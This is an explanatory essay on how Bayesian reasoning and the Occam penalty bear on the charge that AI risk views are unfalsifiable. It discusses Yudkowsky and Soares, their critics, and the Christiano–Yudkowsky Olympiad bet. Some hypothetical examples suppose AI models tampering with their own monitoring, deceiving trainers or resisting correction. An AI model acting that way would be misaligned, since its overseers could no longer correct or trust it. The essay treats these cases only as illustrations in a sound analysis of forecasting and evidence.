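# Vague AI Risk Models and the Bayesian Occam Penalty

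## What is the complaint that AI risk views predict nothing?

Accounts of AI risk describe how advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and estimate how likely that is. Writers on the subject fall roughly into pessimists, who think catastrophe is likely by default, and optimists, who think it is unlikely. Each group holds several different models, and people in each accuse the other of believing things that fit whatever happens. The accusation draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some observation that someone could in principle make. Bayesian inference, the practice of revising probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, replaces this yes-or-no test with a matter of degree. A hypothesis that spread its probability over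 many outcomes becomes less probable relative to a rival that concentrated its probability on the outcome that occurred, and this loss is known as the Occam penalty.

### The charge against the pessimists

A prominent recent statement of the pessimists' case is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. They argue that if companies use anything like current training methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, it will have preferences very different from human ones and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

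Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that nobody could test this thesis. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they open by remarking that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They ask for predictions about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence that already exists. Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory about deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and people train such networks every day. Barnett and colleagues call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has no testable consequences until superintelligence arrives.

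Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to new evidence. The two were writing about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, well before large language models appeared. According to Barnett and colleagues, they did not anticipate those models or predict that systems with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, and have since maintained that their theories were compatible with the new evidence all along. Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's friendliness because its makers trained it to sound friendly and because many different goals could produce friendly talk. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could reason the same way about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals would explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without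 specific evidence.

Parts of this charge are hard to reconcile. Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so, which would mean the theory made a prediction that failed. They also argue that human-like drives explain six pieces of evidence cited by Yudkowsky and Soares better than alien drives do, and in doing so they accept that evidence can bear on the theory.

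When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected to Barnett and colleagues that many risk arguments are logical rather than empirical, and have to be, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter argued that if a person can already think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a superhuman model might find one too. This is a fair point about where the argument gets its force, but it also means that if a certain kind of deception cannot appear in today's systems, those systems provide no evidence for or against the pessimists' view of it.

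### The same charge against the optimists

The commenter 1a3orn made a more demanding version of the complaint under *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On 1a3orn's reading, MIRI puts the chance of doom above 99% because of a deep insight into the nature of intelligence. 1a3orn argued that an insight that good should also yield precise predictions about AI before the catastrophe. Similarly, people warned of a deadly asteroid would want to know where in the sky to look for it before they moved into bunkers.

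Another commenter answered with the cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. Someone who expects the fire to kill the dog predicts that the flames will spread and the room will get hotter. Those predictions distinguish this view from the view that the fire will die down, but not from the view that the fire will grow and the dog will somehow survive. The commenter thought the pessimists were in this position. They had made risky predictions that set them apart from people who doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of what a human mind can) would arrive in their lifetimes, and from people who expected passive tools instead of agents. They had no prediction that set them apart from optimists who also expected powerful, unified, agentic AI, but those optimists had none that set them apart from the pessimists either. The commenter concluded that the demand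 for falsifiable predictions applies equally to both sides.

A further exchange in the same thread supports the point. One participant objected that the pessimists could not claim the idea of AGI within a lifetime as their own, because Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had forecast it in the 1990s. Kurzweil is among the most famous optimists about AI. If he and Yudkowsky both saw AGI coming, its approach is little evidence of which of them is right about what follows.

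Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* directs the complaint at both camps. It criticizes "P(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky's figure is roughly 95 to 100%, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's is 10 to 20%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's is zero. If a roomful of cardiologists read the same scans and gave estimates between 0.1% and 99%, the essay argues, nobody would attribute the spread to the difficulty of the case. An estimate of 30% is also compatible with both survival and extinction, so no outcome would show it to be wrong.

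### Bayes' rule in odds form

To see how much of this survives, it helps to have the rule itself. Take two rival hypotheses, P (a pessimist's model) and O (an optimist's), and some evidence E. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the evidence observed. Bayes' rule in odds form is then

$$\frac{\Pr(P \mid E)}{\Pr(O \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(P)}{\Pr(O)} \times \frac{\Pr(E \mid P)}{\Pr(E \mid O)}$$

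or in words, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the ratio of the likelihoods. That ratio is the Bayes factor. (When a hypothesis has open parameters or comes in several variants, one first averages its likelihood over them.)

Suppose a laboratory plans to run a fixed set of tests to see whether its next model tampers with its own monitoring more often than the last one did. P assigns a probability of 60% to "more often" and O assigns 15%. An onlooker starts with a 20% probability on P, or odds of 1 to 4. The tests show that the new model does tamper more often. The Bayes factor is 60/15 = 4, so the odds become 1 to 1 and the onlooker's probability on P rises to 50%.

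If the result had gone the other way, the likelihoods would have been 40% and 85%, the Bayes factor about 0.47, and the onlooker's probability for P would have dropped from 20% to about 11%. In general, if one result of a test would raise the odds on a hypothesis, some other result has to lower them. A pessimist who cites misbehaving chatbots as support for his view therefore admits that well-behaved ones would have counted at least somewhat against it.

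People often measure evidence in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of the Bayes factor. One bit in favour of P doubles its odds. A factor of 4 is two bits in favour of P, and a factor of 0.47 is about 1.1 bits against it.

The symmetry reply is that if P and O give the same probability to everything that happens before the end, neither side can hold the lack of distinguishing predictions against the other. Every Bayes factor between them is 1, so every result is worth zero bits and the odds stay where they began. But this does not justify 99% confidence either. That confidence means odds of 99 to 1, or about 6.6 bits, and if the evidence so far has supplied none of them, all 6.6 must come from argument made before the evidence. The commenter who defended the pessimists accepted something close to this, and pointed to the quality of arguments and the simplicity of models as other ways to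 decide. An optimist who puts catastrophe at 1% needs the same 6.6 bits in the other direction. So 1a3orn's suspicion was reasonable, but it applies to anyone with an extreme probability, high or low.

### Four complaints that people run together

Someone who calls an AI risk view unfalsifiable may mean that its holders have stated no probabilities. For example, they may say "A superintelligence would kill everyone" without giving a probability for anything an AI system might do in 2027. Without a likelihood for what happens that year, there is no Bayes factor, so those events count neither for nor against the view. This is mostly what Barnett and colleagues mean when they object to the lack of testable predictions about earlier systems.

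Holders of AI risk views may instead state probabilities but spread them widely. A forecaster might give equal chances to superintelligence arriving through language models, computer emulation of a brain, simulated evolution and some method nobody has thought of yet. She will get some credit whichever happens, but never much. Hickey, in *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, had this complaint about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which lists many routes to superintelligence and to disaster. Hickey felt that whenever a critic ruled out one route, another would take its place. Richard Kennaway replied that an aeroplane can also fail in many ways, and that fixing one fatal defect leaves others to look for, yet nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable. Kennaway is right about the outcome, because the chances of separate routes add up and a long list can therefore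 make it more probable. Hickey still has a point about the route, where a diffuse forecast does worse than one that named the correct route in advance.

Other views make the same predictions as their rivals. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both give a 90% chance that AI agents will do a week's programming unaided by the end of 2027. The forecast is sharp and could fail badly, but the result won't help an onlooker decide which of them to believe about catastrophe. That requires an event on which their forecasts differ. *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, the post that prompted 1a3orn's comment, was an attempt to find one. Its author wanted a testable claim about controlling AI that would be strong evidence on whether extreme precautions are necessary, that the public would notice, and that an AI company would still be willing to endorse. The author left finding such a claim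 as an open problem and thought the whole plan extremely unrealistic.

Finally, people may reinterpret a view once the result is known. For example, a writer who expected obedient AI to be very hard to build might see obedient chatbots and explain that he never meant weak systems. Barnett and colleagues suspect Yudkowsky and Soares of either doing this or having been vague from the start, and say it makes no difference which. But the difference is large when predictions are scored by the probability they gave to the outcome. If AI turns out to be obedient, a writer who was vague all along and gave that outcome 50% loses one bit against a rival who was certain of it. A writer who gave it 5% loses 4.3 bits, but admits to losing only one if he now talks as if he had given it 50%. Without a record from before the event, a reader can't tell whether a writer was vague or is reinterpreting.

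### "Cannot be refuted" and "cannot lose probability"

Refuting a hypothesis, in Popper's sense, requires observing an outcome to which it gave a likelihood of zero. But a hypothesis can lose probability just by giving the observed outcome a lower likelihood than a rival did. "Compatible with the evidence" means only that the likelihood was above zero. In the laboratory example, O was compatible with the result, to which it gave 15%, but still lost two bits.

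A claim can have either of the two properties without the other. Suppose someone claims that a company will one day lose control of an AI system for a month. No number of years without a case can refute this, because one could still happen later, but a single case would refute the opposite claim that no company ever will. Under the strict definition, then, only the second claim is falsifiable. But suppose the believer puts the chance at 20% a year and the doubter puts it at 2%. After five years without a case, the believer's likelihood is 0.8 to the fifth power, about 0.33, and the doubter's is about 0.90. The Bayes factor is 0.36, or roughly 1.5 bits in the doubter's favour. The believer's claim has not been refuted, but its odds relative to the doubter's have fallen by nearly two thirds. This calculation is possible only because the believer named a yearly rate, and without one he would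 again be predicting nothing.

Hickey had said that no amount of evidence against the theory would ever be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that even if the theory were unfalsifiable, enough evidence could in principle still change people's minds about it. Hickey agreed that Bostrom's way of arguing makes sense once one gives up the binary test of falsifiability, because ruling out one scenario then lowers the total probability without having to bring it to zero.

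In the opposite case, evidence could nearly refute two hypotheses without shifting probability from one to the other. If a pessimist and an optimist each give a ten-year halt in AI progress one chance in a thousand, a halt would count heavily against both views but leave the odds between them unchanged.

This also bears on Cosmos Institute's complaint about P(doom), that when one person says 95% and another says 50%, no observation could settle which is right. For simplicity, we can treat the two figures as degrees of belief in P as against O, and assume that both people accept the likelihoods from the laboratory example. If ten independent tests of that kind all come out "not more often", the first person drops from 95% to about 1% and the second from 50% to about 0.05%. They then nearly agree, without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. So a P(doom) can be tested against evidence,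 provided that the person giving it also says what they expect to see along the way and how strongly that bears on the outcome. The figure alone doesn't include this information. The essay's better argument is that nobody has a tested model connecting laboratory findings about deceptive behaviour to the chance of extinction, in the way that epidemiologists could connect hospital admissions to COVID deaths. Two people who disagree about that connection will disagree about the likelihoods, so ten tests may not bring them together.

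No evidence can change a P(doom) of exactly 0% or 100%. Cosmos Institute criticizes Andreessen's estimate of zero because nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never arisen. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives another reason to reject it. Zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero, so a person who means it literally could not raise his estimate whatever he saw. A literal 100%, the top of Yudkowsky's range, has the same defect.

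## How does Bayesian inference penalise a hypothesis that spreads its probability?

The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the possible results of an observation must add up to one, so giving one result more probability leaves less for the others. Only the probability assigned to the result that occurred enters the Bayes factor, so the rest is wasted. This waste is the Occam penalty, and it arises without anyone adding a preference for simple or bold theories.

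*Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, illustrates the penalty with a die that may have 6, 12 or 60 sides and shows a 5. The probability of rolling a 5 is 1/6, 1/12 or 1/60 respectively, so the roll favours the six-sided die by 2 to 1 over the twelve-sided one and by 10 to 1 over the sixty-sided one. A 9 would have ruled out the six-sided die and favoured the twelve-sided die over the sixty-sided one by 5 to 1. The post traces the idea to 1930s work by Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist.

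### Averaging over what a hypothesis leaves open

A die has fixed probabilities, but most hypotheses about AI leave something open. Suppose a forecaster holds that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every $w$ months, and says only that $w$ lies somewhere between 2 and 22. Each value of $w$ gives the data $E$ a different likelihood. To get one figure for the whole hypothesis $H$, we average these likelihoods, weighting each by the probability density $p(w \mid H)$ that the hypothesis gave to that value beforehand:

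$$\Pr(E \mid H) = \int \Pr(E \mid w, H)\, p(w \mid H)\, dw$$

This average is the marginal likelihood. Rasmussen and Ghahramani explain in *Occam's Razor* that it is the probability of generating the observed data from open parameters picked at random from the prior. A hypothesis that could easily have generated many other data sets is unlikely to generate this one.

The physicist David MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, breaks the integral into two factors. Once the data are in, usually only a narrow range of $w$ still fits them well. The function under the integral then has a single peak at the best-fitting value $\hat{w}$, and the area under a peak is roughly its height times its width. The height is $\Pr(E \mid \hat{w}, H) \times p(\hat{w} \mid H)$. Call the width $\delta$. If the hypothesis had spread its prior evenly over a range of width $\Delta$, then $p(\hat{w}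 \mid H)$ is $1/\Delta$, and

$$\Pr(E \mid H) \approx \Pr(E \mid \hat{w}, H) \times \frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

The first term is the best-fit likelihood, which is the probability the hypothesis gives the data when its parameter is set to the value that fits best. The second is the Occam factor, which is the width of the parameter range that remains plausible after seeing the data, divided by the width of the range the hypothesis allowed beforehand.

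In the example, the prior range is 20 months wide. If the data narrow it to about one month around $w = 5$, the Occam factor is about 1/20. A rival who had predicted five months from the start fits equally well and has no free parameter to average over, so the data favour her by about 20 to 1, or 4.3 bits. If she had predicted twelve months, her fit might have been so bad that she lost to the vaguer forecaster despite his Occam factor.

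MacKay also describes the Occam factor in terms of sub-models. If we divide the 20-month range into twenty one-month hypotheses and only one fits the data, the Occam factor is one over the number of sub-models, or 1/20. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Interpolation*, he treats models with the same parameters but different priors as different models. So "doubling every 2 to 22 months" and "doubling every 4 to 6 months" are separate hypotheses with separate marginal likelihoods, even if supporters of both say only that AI is improving exponentially.

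### A number sequence and a planet

MacKay's best-known example starts from the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people would continue with 15 and 19, on the rule "add 4". But calculating $-x^3/11 + 9x^2/11 + 23/11$, where $x$ is the previous number, also produces the sequence exactly, and continues it with −19.9 and 1043.8. Fit therefore can't be the reason to prefer "add 4".

MacKay compares the two families that the rules come from. In the "add $n$" family, the first number and $n$ can each be any whole number from −50 to 50. That makes 101 × 101 combinations, only one of which yields the sequence, so the marginal likelihood is about 0.0001. The cubic family has the same choice of first number and three fractions to set, each with a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. Within those limits there are four ways to write −1/11 (as −2/22, for instance), four ways to write 9/11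 and two ways to write 23/11. The marginal likelihood is therefore

$$\frac{1}{101} \times \left(\frac{4}{101 \times 50}\right)^2 \times \frac{2}{101 \times 50} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-12}$$

At equal prior odds, the four numbers make "add $n$" about forty million times more probable than the cubic family, a difference of 25 bits. MacKay could have given arithmetic progressions a higher prior because they are more common, but he didn't need to. He says the exact figure depends on the ranges he chose, but that there would be some penalty on the cubic family regardless.

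A case from astronomy is closer to the dispute over AI, because it involves theories that their supporters could adjust to fit the data. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, discuss the orbit of Mercury. Its closest point to the Sun shifts a little each century, and Newton's theory left about 43 arc-seconds of that shift unexplained. Astronomers proposed an undiscovered planet, rings of matter around the Sun, a slightly flattened Sun, and an exponent in the law of gravity that was not exactly 2. Each proposal contained a quantity that its supporters could set to match the measurement. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave 42.9 arc-seconds and had no such quantity to adjust.

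Jefferys and Berger use a measured value of 41.6, with a standard error of 2.0, which the astronomer Charles Lane Poor published in 1921 in a paper against relativity. They represent the "fudged Newtonian" theories by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50, because a much larger effect would have shown up in the orbits of other planets. The probability density at 41.6 is about 0.16 under Einstein's theory and 0.0056 under the fudged one, a Bayes factor of 28.6 in Einstein's favour. They also show that this factor would be at least 27.76 whatever the width of the bell curve. With its adjustable quantity set to the best-fitting value, the fudged theory would have had a density of 0.20, slightly higher than Einstein's. It did worse overall because its probability was also spread over shifts such as −60, 5 and 90.

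A supporter of the adjustable theories could have truthfully said that 41.6 was compatible with them, but that result still favoured Einstein's theory by nearly five bits. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of similarly saying that new findings in AI are compatible with their views.

### Parameters, length and spread

The losing theories about the number sequence and about Mercury both had more adjustable parameters than the winners. But *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor* (Murray and Ghahramani, 2005) shows that the penalty depends on how widely a model spreads its probability over possible data sets, not on how many parameters it has. MacKay had illustrated the penalty with a sketch in which all possible data sets lie along a horizontal axis, a simple model's probability forms a tall narrow hump, and a complex model's forms a low wide one. Murray and Ghahramani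 calculated the actual curves for a problem small enough to list every data set.

They took nine points in a three-by-three grid and gave each point one of two labels, which makes 512 possible labellings. Three of their models, with one, two and three adjustable weights, use a straight line to roughly separate the two labels. Only the three-weight model lets the line miss the centre of the grid. A fourth model has no adjustable parameters and gives every labelling a probability of 1/512.

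MacKay's sketch was partly right. The three-weight model can imitate the two smaller ones, and it spread its probability over more labellings than they did. For one labelling that a line through the centre separates, some settings of the three weights fit better than any setting of two, yet the two-weight model had the higher marginal likelihood. However, the model with no parameters spread its probability most widely of the four. It gave simple patterns less probability than the others did, and had the highest marginal likelihood on labellings that no straight line separates well. Murray and Ghahramani point out that another model without parameters could give probability 1/8 to each of eight labellings and none to the remaining 504. They conclude that "parameter counting has no real meaning". They also could not put the labellings in a single order from simple to complex, since the two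 that the three-weight model made most probable were among the least probable under the one-weight and two-weight models.

The priors let the models' weights vary widely, yet the models made sharp predictions, because large weights mean a sharp boundary between the labels. Narrower priors would have made the models more like the uniform one. The penalty therefore applies to vagueness about outcomes, not vagueness about causes. A pessimist who has no idea which of many mechanisms will operate can still predict sharply that an AI system will resist correction, provided that most of the mechanisms lead to resistance. If some lead to resistance, some to obedience and some to systems that don't work, his prediction is diffuse, however much he has written about each.

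Rasmussen and Ghahramani found much the same when they fitted curves to 24 noisy points from a step-shaped function. They built the curves by adding waves of increasing frequency. When all the waves had the same prior, the marginal likelihood peaked at about six frequencies and fell as they added more. When they chose priors that kept the high-frequency waves small, adding more did not lower the marginal likelihood. The penalty depended on how jagged the curves could be, regardless of how many parameters they had. MacKay also endorsed using models "the size of a house" if one believes in them, in a reply to the statistician Andrew Gelman quoted in Gelman's blog post *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011). He called people deluded if they favour simpler models for some arbitrary reason, and claimed that honest Bayesian modelling applies the razor anyway.

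The length of an argument is just as poor a guide to its simplicity. Jefferys and Berger imagine a prankster friend tossing a coin to decide who does a chore. They count "the coin has two heads" as a simpler hypothesis than "the coin is fair", because a two-headed coin can produce only one sequence. Five heads in a row favour the two-headed coin by 32 to 1. In this sense, a 400-page book that makes a definite forecast for 2028 is simpler than the remark that anything could happen.

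### A question with ten answers

Suppose a question about AI in 2028 has ten possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. A diffuse view gives each answer a probability of 0.1. A sharp view gives 0.7 to one answer and divides the remaining 0.3 equally among the other nine, about 0.033 each. If the answer given 0.7 is correct, the Bayes factor is 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1 in favour of the sharp view. If any other answer is correct, the factor is 0.1/0.033, or 3 to 1 against the sharp view. An overconfident version of the sharp view puts 0.99 on the same answer and about 0.0011 on each of the others. Compared with the diffuse view, the odds in its favour rise only a little, to 9.9 to 1, if that answer is correct, but the odds against it rise to 90 to 1 if another answer is.

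To find out how a view will do on average, we weight the bits from each result by how often that result occurs. If the sharp view's probabilities are the true ones, it can expect to gain

$$0.7 \times \log_2 7 + 0.3 \times \log_2 \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.97 - 0.48 \approx 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

on the diffuse view. If instead all ten answers really are equally likely, the named answer comes up only a tenth of the time, and the sharp view can expect to lose about 1.1 bits.

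| Probability on the named answer | If the named answer is correct | If another answer is correct | Expected bits if this view is true | Expected bits if the diffuse view is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 to 1 for | 3 to 1 against | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 to 1 for | 90 to 1 against | +3.2 | −5.5 |

A forecast that puts most of its probability on one answer can be badly overconfident and still do better than one that spreads its probability evenly, provided that its answer is right fairly often. On average, the 0.7 forecast gains on the diffuse view if the true chance of its named answer is above roughly 36%. For the 0.99 forecast, the threshold is about 66%.

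There is also a limit to how much the diffuse view can lose. It gave 0.1 to whatever happened and no rival can have given more than 1, so it can lose by at most 10 to 1, or 3.3 bits, on this question. With two possible answers the limit would be one bit, and with a thousand it would be about ten. A sharp view's losses have no such limit, because the probability it leaves for the other answers can be arbitrarily small. Calling someone's view of AI diffuse is therefore a fairly mild criticism when it concerns a single question, though the losses can accumulate over a series of forecasts.

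Even the 0.1 depends on what counts as an answer. Murray and Ghahramani note that instead of giving all 512 labellings equal probability, one could give equal probability to each possible number of positive labels, from zero to nine. A grid of nine positive labels has a probability of 1/512 under the first choice and 1/10 under the second, though both choices seem to assume nothing. Someone who says he has no idea what AI will do in 2028 has not yet given any probabilities, and he could assign them in more than one way.

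Bayesian inference penalises a hypothesis only relative to a rival that gave the observed evidence a higher probability. Someone who believes that a coin is fair gives any particular sequence of twenty tosses a probability of about one in a million, but nobody doubts the coin because one of those sequences comes up. The low probability would matter only if someone else had written down the exact sequence beforehand. A critic who counts a low likelihood against the pessimists therefore has to say what probability the optimists gave to the same event.

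### Yudkowsky's own statement of the rule

The coin example comes from *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (Yudkowsky, 2005), which teaches the same rule. Yudkowsky compares probability to a lump of clay that must be divided among the possible outcomes and can't be added to. In his main example, an experiment gives a whole number from 0 to 99. A precise theory puts 90% on the number 51, and a vague one spreads 90% evenly over the fifties, or 9% on each number. If the result is 51, both predictions are correct, but the odds shift by a factor of 10 towards the precise theory. To match that theory's 90% on every number in the fifties, the vague theory would need probabilities adding up to 900%.

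Yudkowsky also gives a case where the vague theory wins. If three runs give 52, 51 and 58, it beats the precise theory by a factor of nearly 800, and the precise theory does no better than complete ignorance. A theory that had put 90% on the numbers below 10 would do worse than ignorance. He warns that people usually judge an explanation by how well it seems to fit an event, and that these feelings of fit, unlike probabilities, don't have to sum to a fixed total across the possible outcomes. He cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote in 1631 that witch trials treated a bad life as proof of guilt and a good life as proof too, since witches were said to take care to appear virtuous.

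People now make much the same criticism of Yudkowsky's own views. To meet his essay's standard, a reply would have to show how much probability his theory assigned to friendly chatbots before they existed.

The essay also contains a defence that a pessimist might use. Darwin's theory made no numerical predictions in the nineteenth century, but it seemed to require an Earth at least hundreds of millions of years old. Physicists calculated precisely that the Sun could have burned for at most 40 million years, but they were wrong because they didn't know about nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky calls theories like Darwin's "semitechnical" and argues that enough correct predictions at 80% confidence can establish one. This is a good reason not to dismiss a theory because it lacks equations. But it helps pessimists only as far as their theory resembles Darwin's, which was definite enough about the Earth's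 age to contradict the best physics of the day.

### Sharpness after the fact

A hypothesis made up after the result to give that result a probability of 1 has a higher marginal likelihood than any serious theory, but its prior probability is low. MacKay discusses this as the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, a name from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. There is a similar hypothesis for every data set that might have occurred, and they all have to share the prior probability given to the whole class. Yudkowsky works this out for a coin that has a 1% chance of being fixed to produce some particular sequence. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, so each version of the fixed coin starts with about a thousandth of that 1%. The tosses then favour the matching version over a fair coin by 1,024 to 1, which brings its probability back to 1%. We then know which sequence the coin is fixed to produce, if it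 is fixed, but the probability that it is fixed is still 1%.

Barnett and colleagues' example of the coworker who poisons cookies is a hypothesis of this kind. It predicts the cookies perfectly, but before they appeared nobody would have picked out this plan from all the things a malicious coworker might do. The friendliness of chatbots is different if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it comes from training, since anyone who knew about the training could have predicted it. It would then be no evidence for or against their theory.

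The same accounting applies to a group of forecasters. If ten pessimists each put 0.7 on a different answer to the question about 2028, one of them is bound to be right and will gain 7 to 1 on the diffuse view. But if we weight the ten equally, the group's probability for that answer is $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.033$, which is 0.1. This is the same probability the diffuse view gave, so the group gains nothing on that view by pointing afterwards to the member who was right.

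## How does the penalty add up over a series of forecasts?

Since a diffuse view can lose at most one bit on a yes-or-no question, most of the evidence against it has to come from longer records. Suppose a hypothesis $H$ faces a series of results $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n$. The probability it gives to the whole series is the probability it gives to the first result, times the probability it gives to the second in light of the first, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

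$$\log_2 \Pr(e_1, \dots, e_n \mid H) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \Pr(e_i \mid e_1, \dots, e_{i-1}, H)$$

This is the chain rule. The left side is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. Each term on the right is a log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores zero, and everyone else scores below zero. Subtracting one hypothesis's total from another's gives the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them, in bits, provided that each forecast takes account of everything that came before it.

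The statistician Philip Dawid built a general approach on this idea in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". To judge a statistical method, one uses it to forecast each result from the earlier ones and scores the forecasts as the results come in. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, points out that an observation never contributes to its own forecast. A writer who adjusts his view to fit a result therefore gets no credit for that result, though the adjustment may help him forecast the next one.

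### A vague forecaster who learns

Suppose an AI company submits each new model to an outside audit. One forecaster thinks that every model has the same unknown chance $\theta$ of passing, and she treats all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She gives the first model a probability of 1/2. If it passes, high values of $\theta$ become more plausible and she gives the second model 2/3. After two passes she gives the third 3/4. Her probability for three passes in a row is

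$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4} = \int_0^1 \theta^3 \, d\theta$$

The integral is her marginal likelihood calculated all at once, and it agrees with the product of her forecasts.

A rival who says 90% every time assigns three passes a probability of 0.729. The Bayes factor is 2.9 in his favour, or 1.5 bits, with 0.85 bits from the first audit, 0.43 from the second and 0.26 from the third. The vague forecaster therefore incurs most of her Occam penalty early, while she still has most to learn. If the passes continue, her forecasts exceed 90% from the tenth audit onwards, and after 34 straight passes she is ahead overall.

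If exactly one of the three models fails, the probabilities she gave to the three outcomes multiply to 1/12 whichever model it is, although the individual forecasts differ. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2019) notes that the log scores have the same sum for any ordering of the data, and shows that the log score is the only coherent scoring rule when the order carries no information. Squared error, another common way to score forecasts, would give her a total of 0.92 if the last model failed and 0.94 if the first one did.

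### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, while debating how suddenly AI would become powerful, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard in any of the years 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and after emailing him, Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16%.

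Christiano also announced beforehand how much each result would count. If an AI won gold, the Bayes factor would be 16/8 = 2, or one bit in Yudkowsky's favor. If none did, the factor would be 92/84, about 1.1, or roughly an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favor. The second result would count for less because both men already considered gold unlikely.

This bet could not have been expected to reveal much. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky's average gain was

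$$0.16 \times 1 - 0.84 \times 0.13 \approx 0.05 \text{ bits}$$

and if it was 8%, Christiano's was about 0.04. At 0.05 bits a question, it would take some 130 independent questions to accumulate the 6.6 bits that separate even odds from 99% confidence. Christiano called such updates "slow going" and wished for a bigger portfolio of bets.

He also suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than a factor of two if gold came, and suggested that Yudkowsky state a higher probability in advance. One commenter gave 30%. A forecaster at that figure would have gained 1.9 bits on Christiano if gold came, but lost 0.4 bits instead of an eighth if it didn't. Under the log score, a forecaster can gain more when the event happens only by risking a larger loss when it doesn't. The gain depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so when the event happens, 16% against 8% earns the same one bit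 as 67% against 33%.

### How the bet ended

Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money, ran a question on the wager that would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out his conditions for conceding in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wanted a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had answered enough of that year's problems fully correctly to win gold. The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and submit a single proof for each. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

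The deadline was still somewhat ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which might include a system built after the contest. Christiano said he would have given about a 10% probability to a version that allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit and that Olympiad coordinators graded them. The organisers confirmed the answers but did not examine the system or how the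 company had used it. OpenAI took part unofficially and had three former medallists grade its model's proofs.

These results met even the stricter reading of the deadline. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed it. Yudkowsky had therefore earned one bit under the scoring Christiano had published three years earlier.

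Christiano's second prediction gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem. In 2025 that was the sixth problem, and neither company's model solved it. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this made the outcome less clear-cut than the medal suggested, because Christiano had mostly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problems. But Christiano had named gold as the main prediction and given it its own probability, so his success with the second prediction doesn't cancel his loss on gold.

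### How much credit the winner deserves

Christiano's post at first went further than the one bit, saying that an onlooker who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal. One commenter objected that this did not follow, and proposed a factor of 1.05 for gold and 1.005 for no gold. The commenter argued that neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question, and that a yes-or-no result leaves out useful detail, such as whether the medal came in 2022 or 2025.

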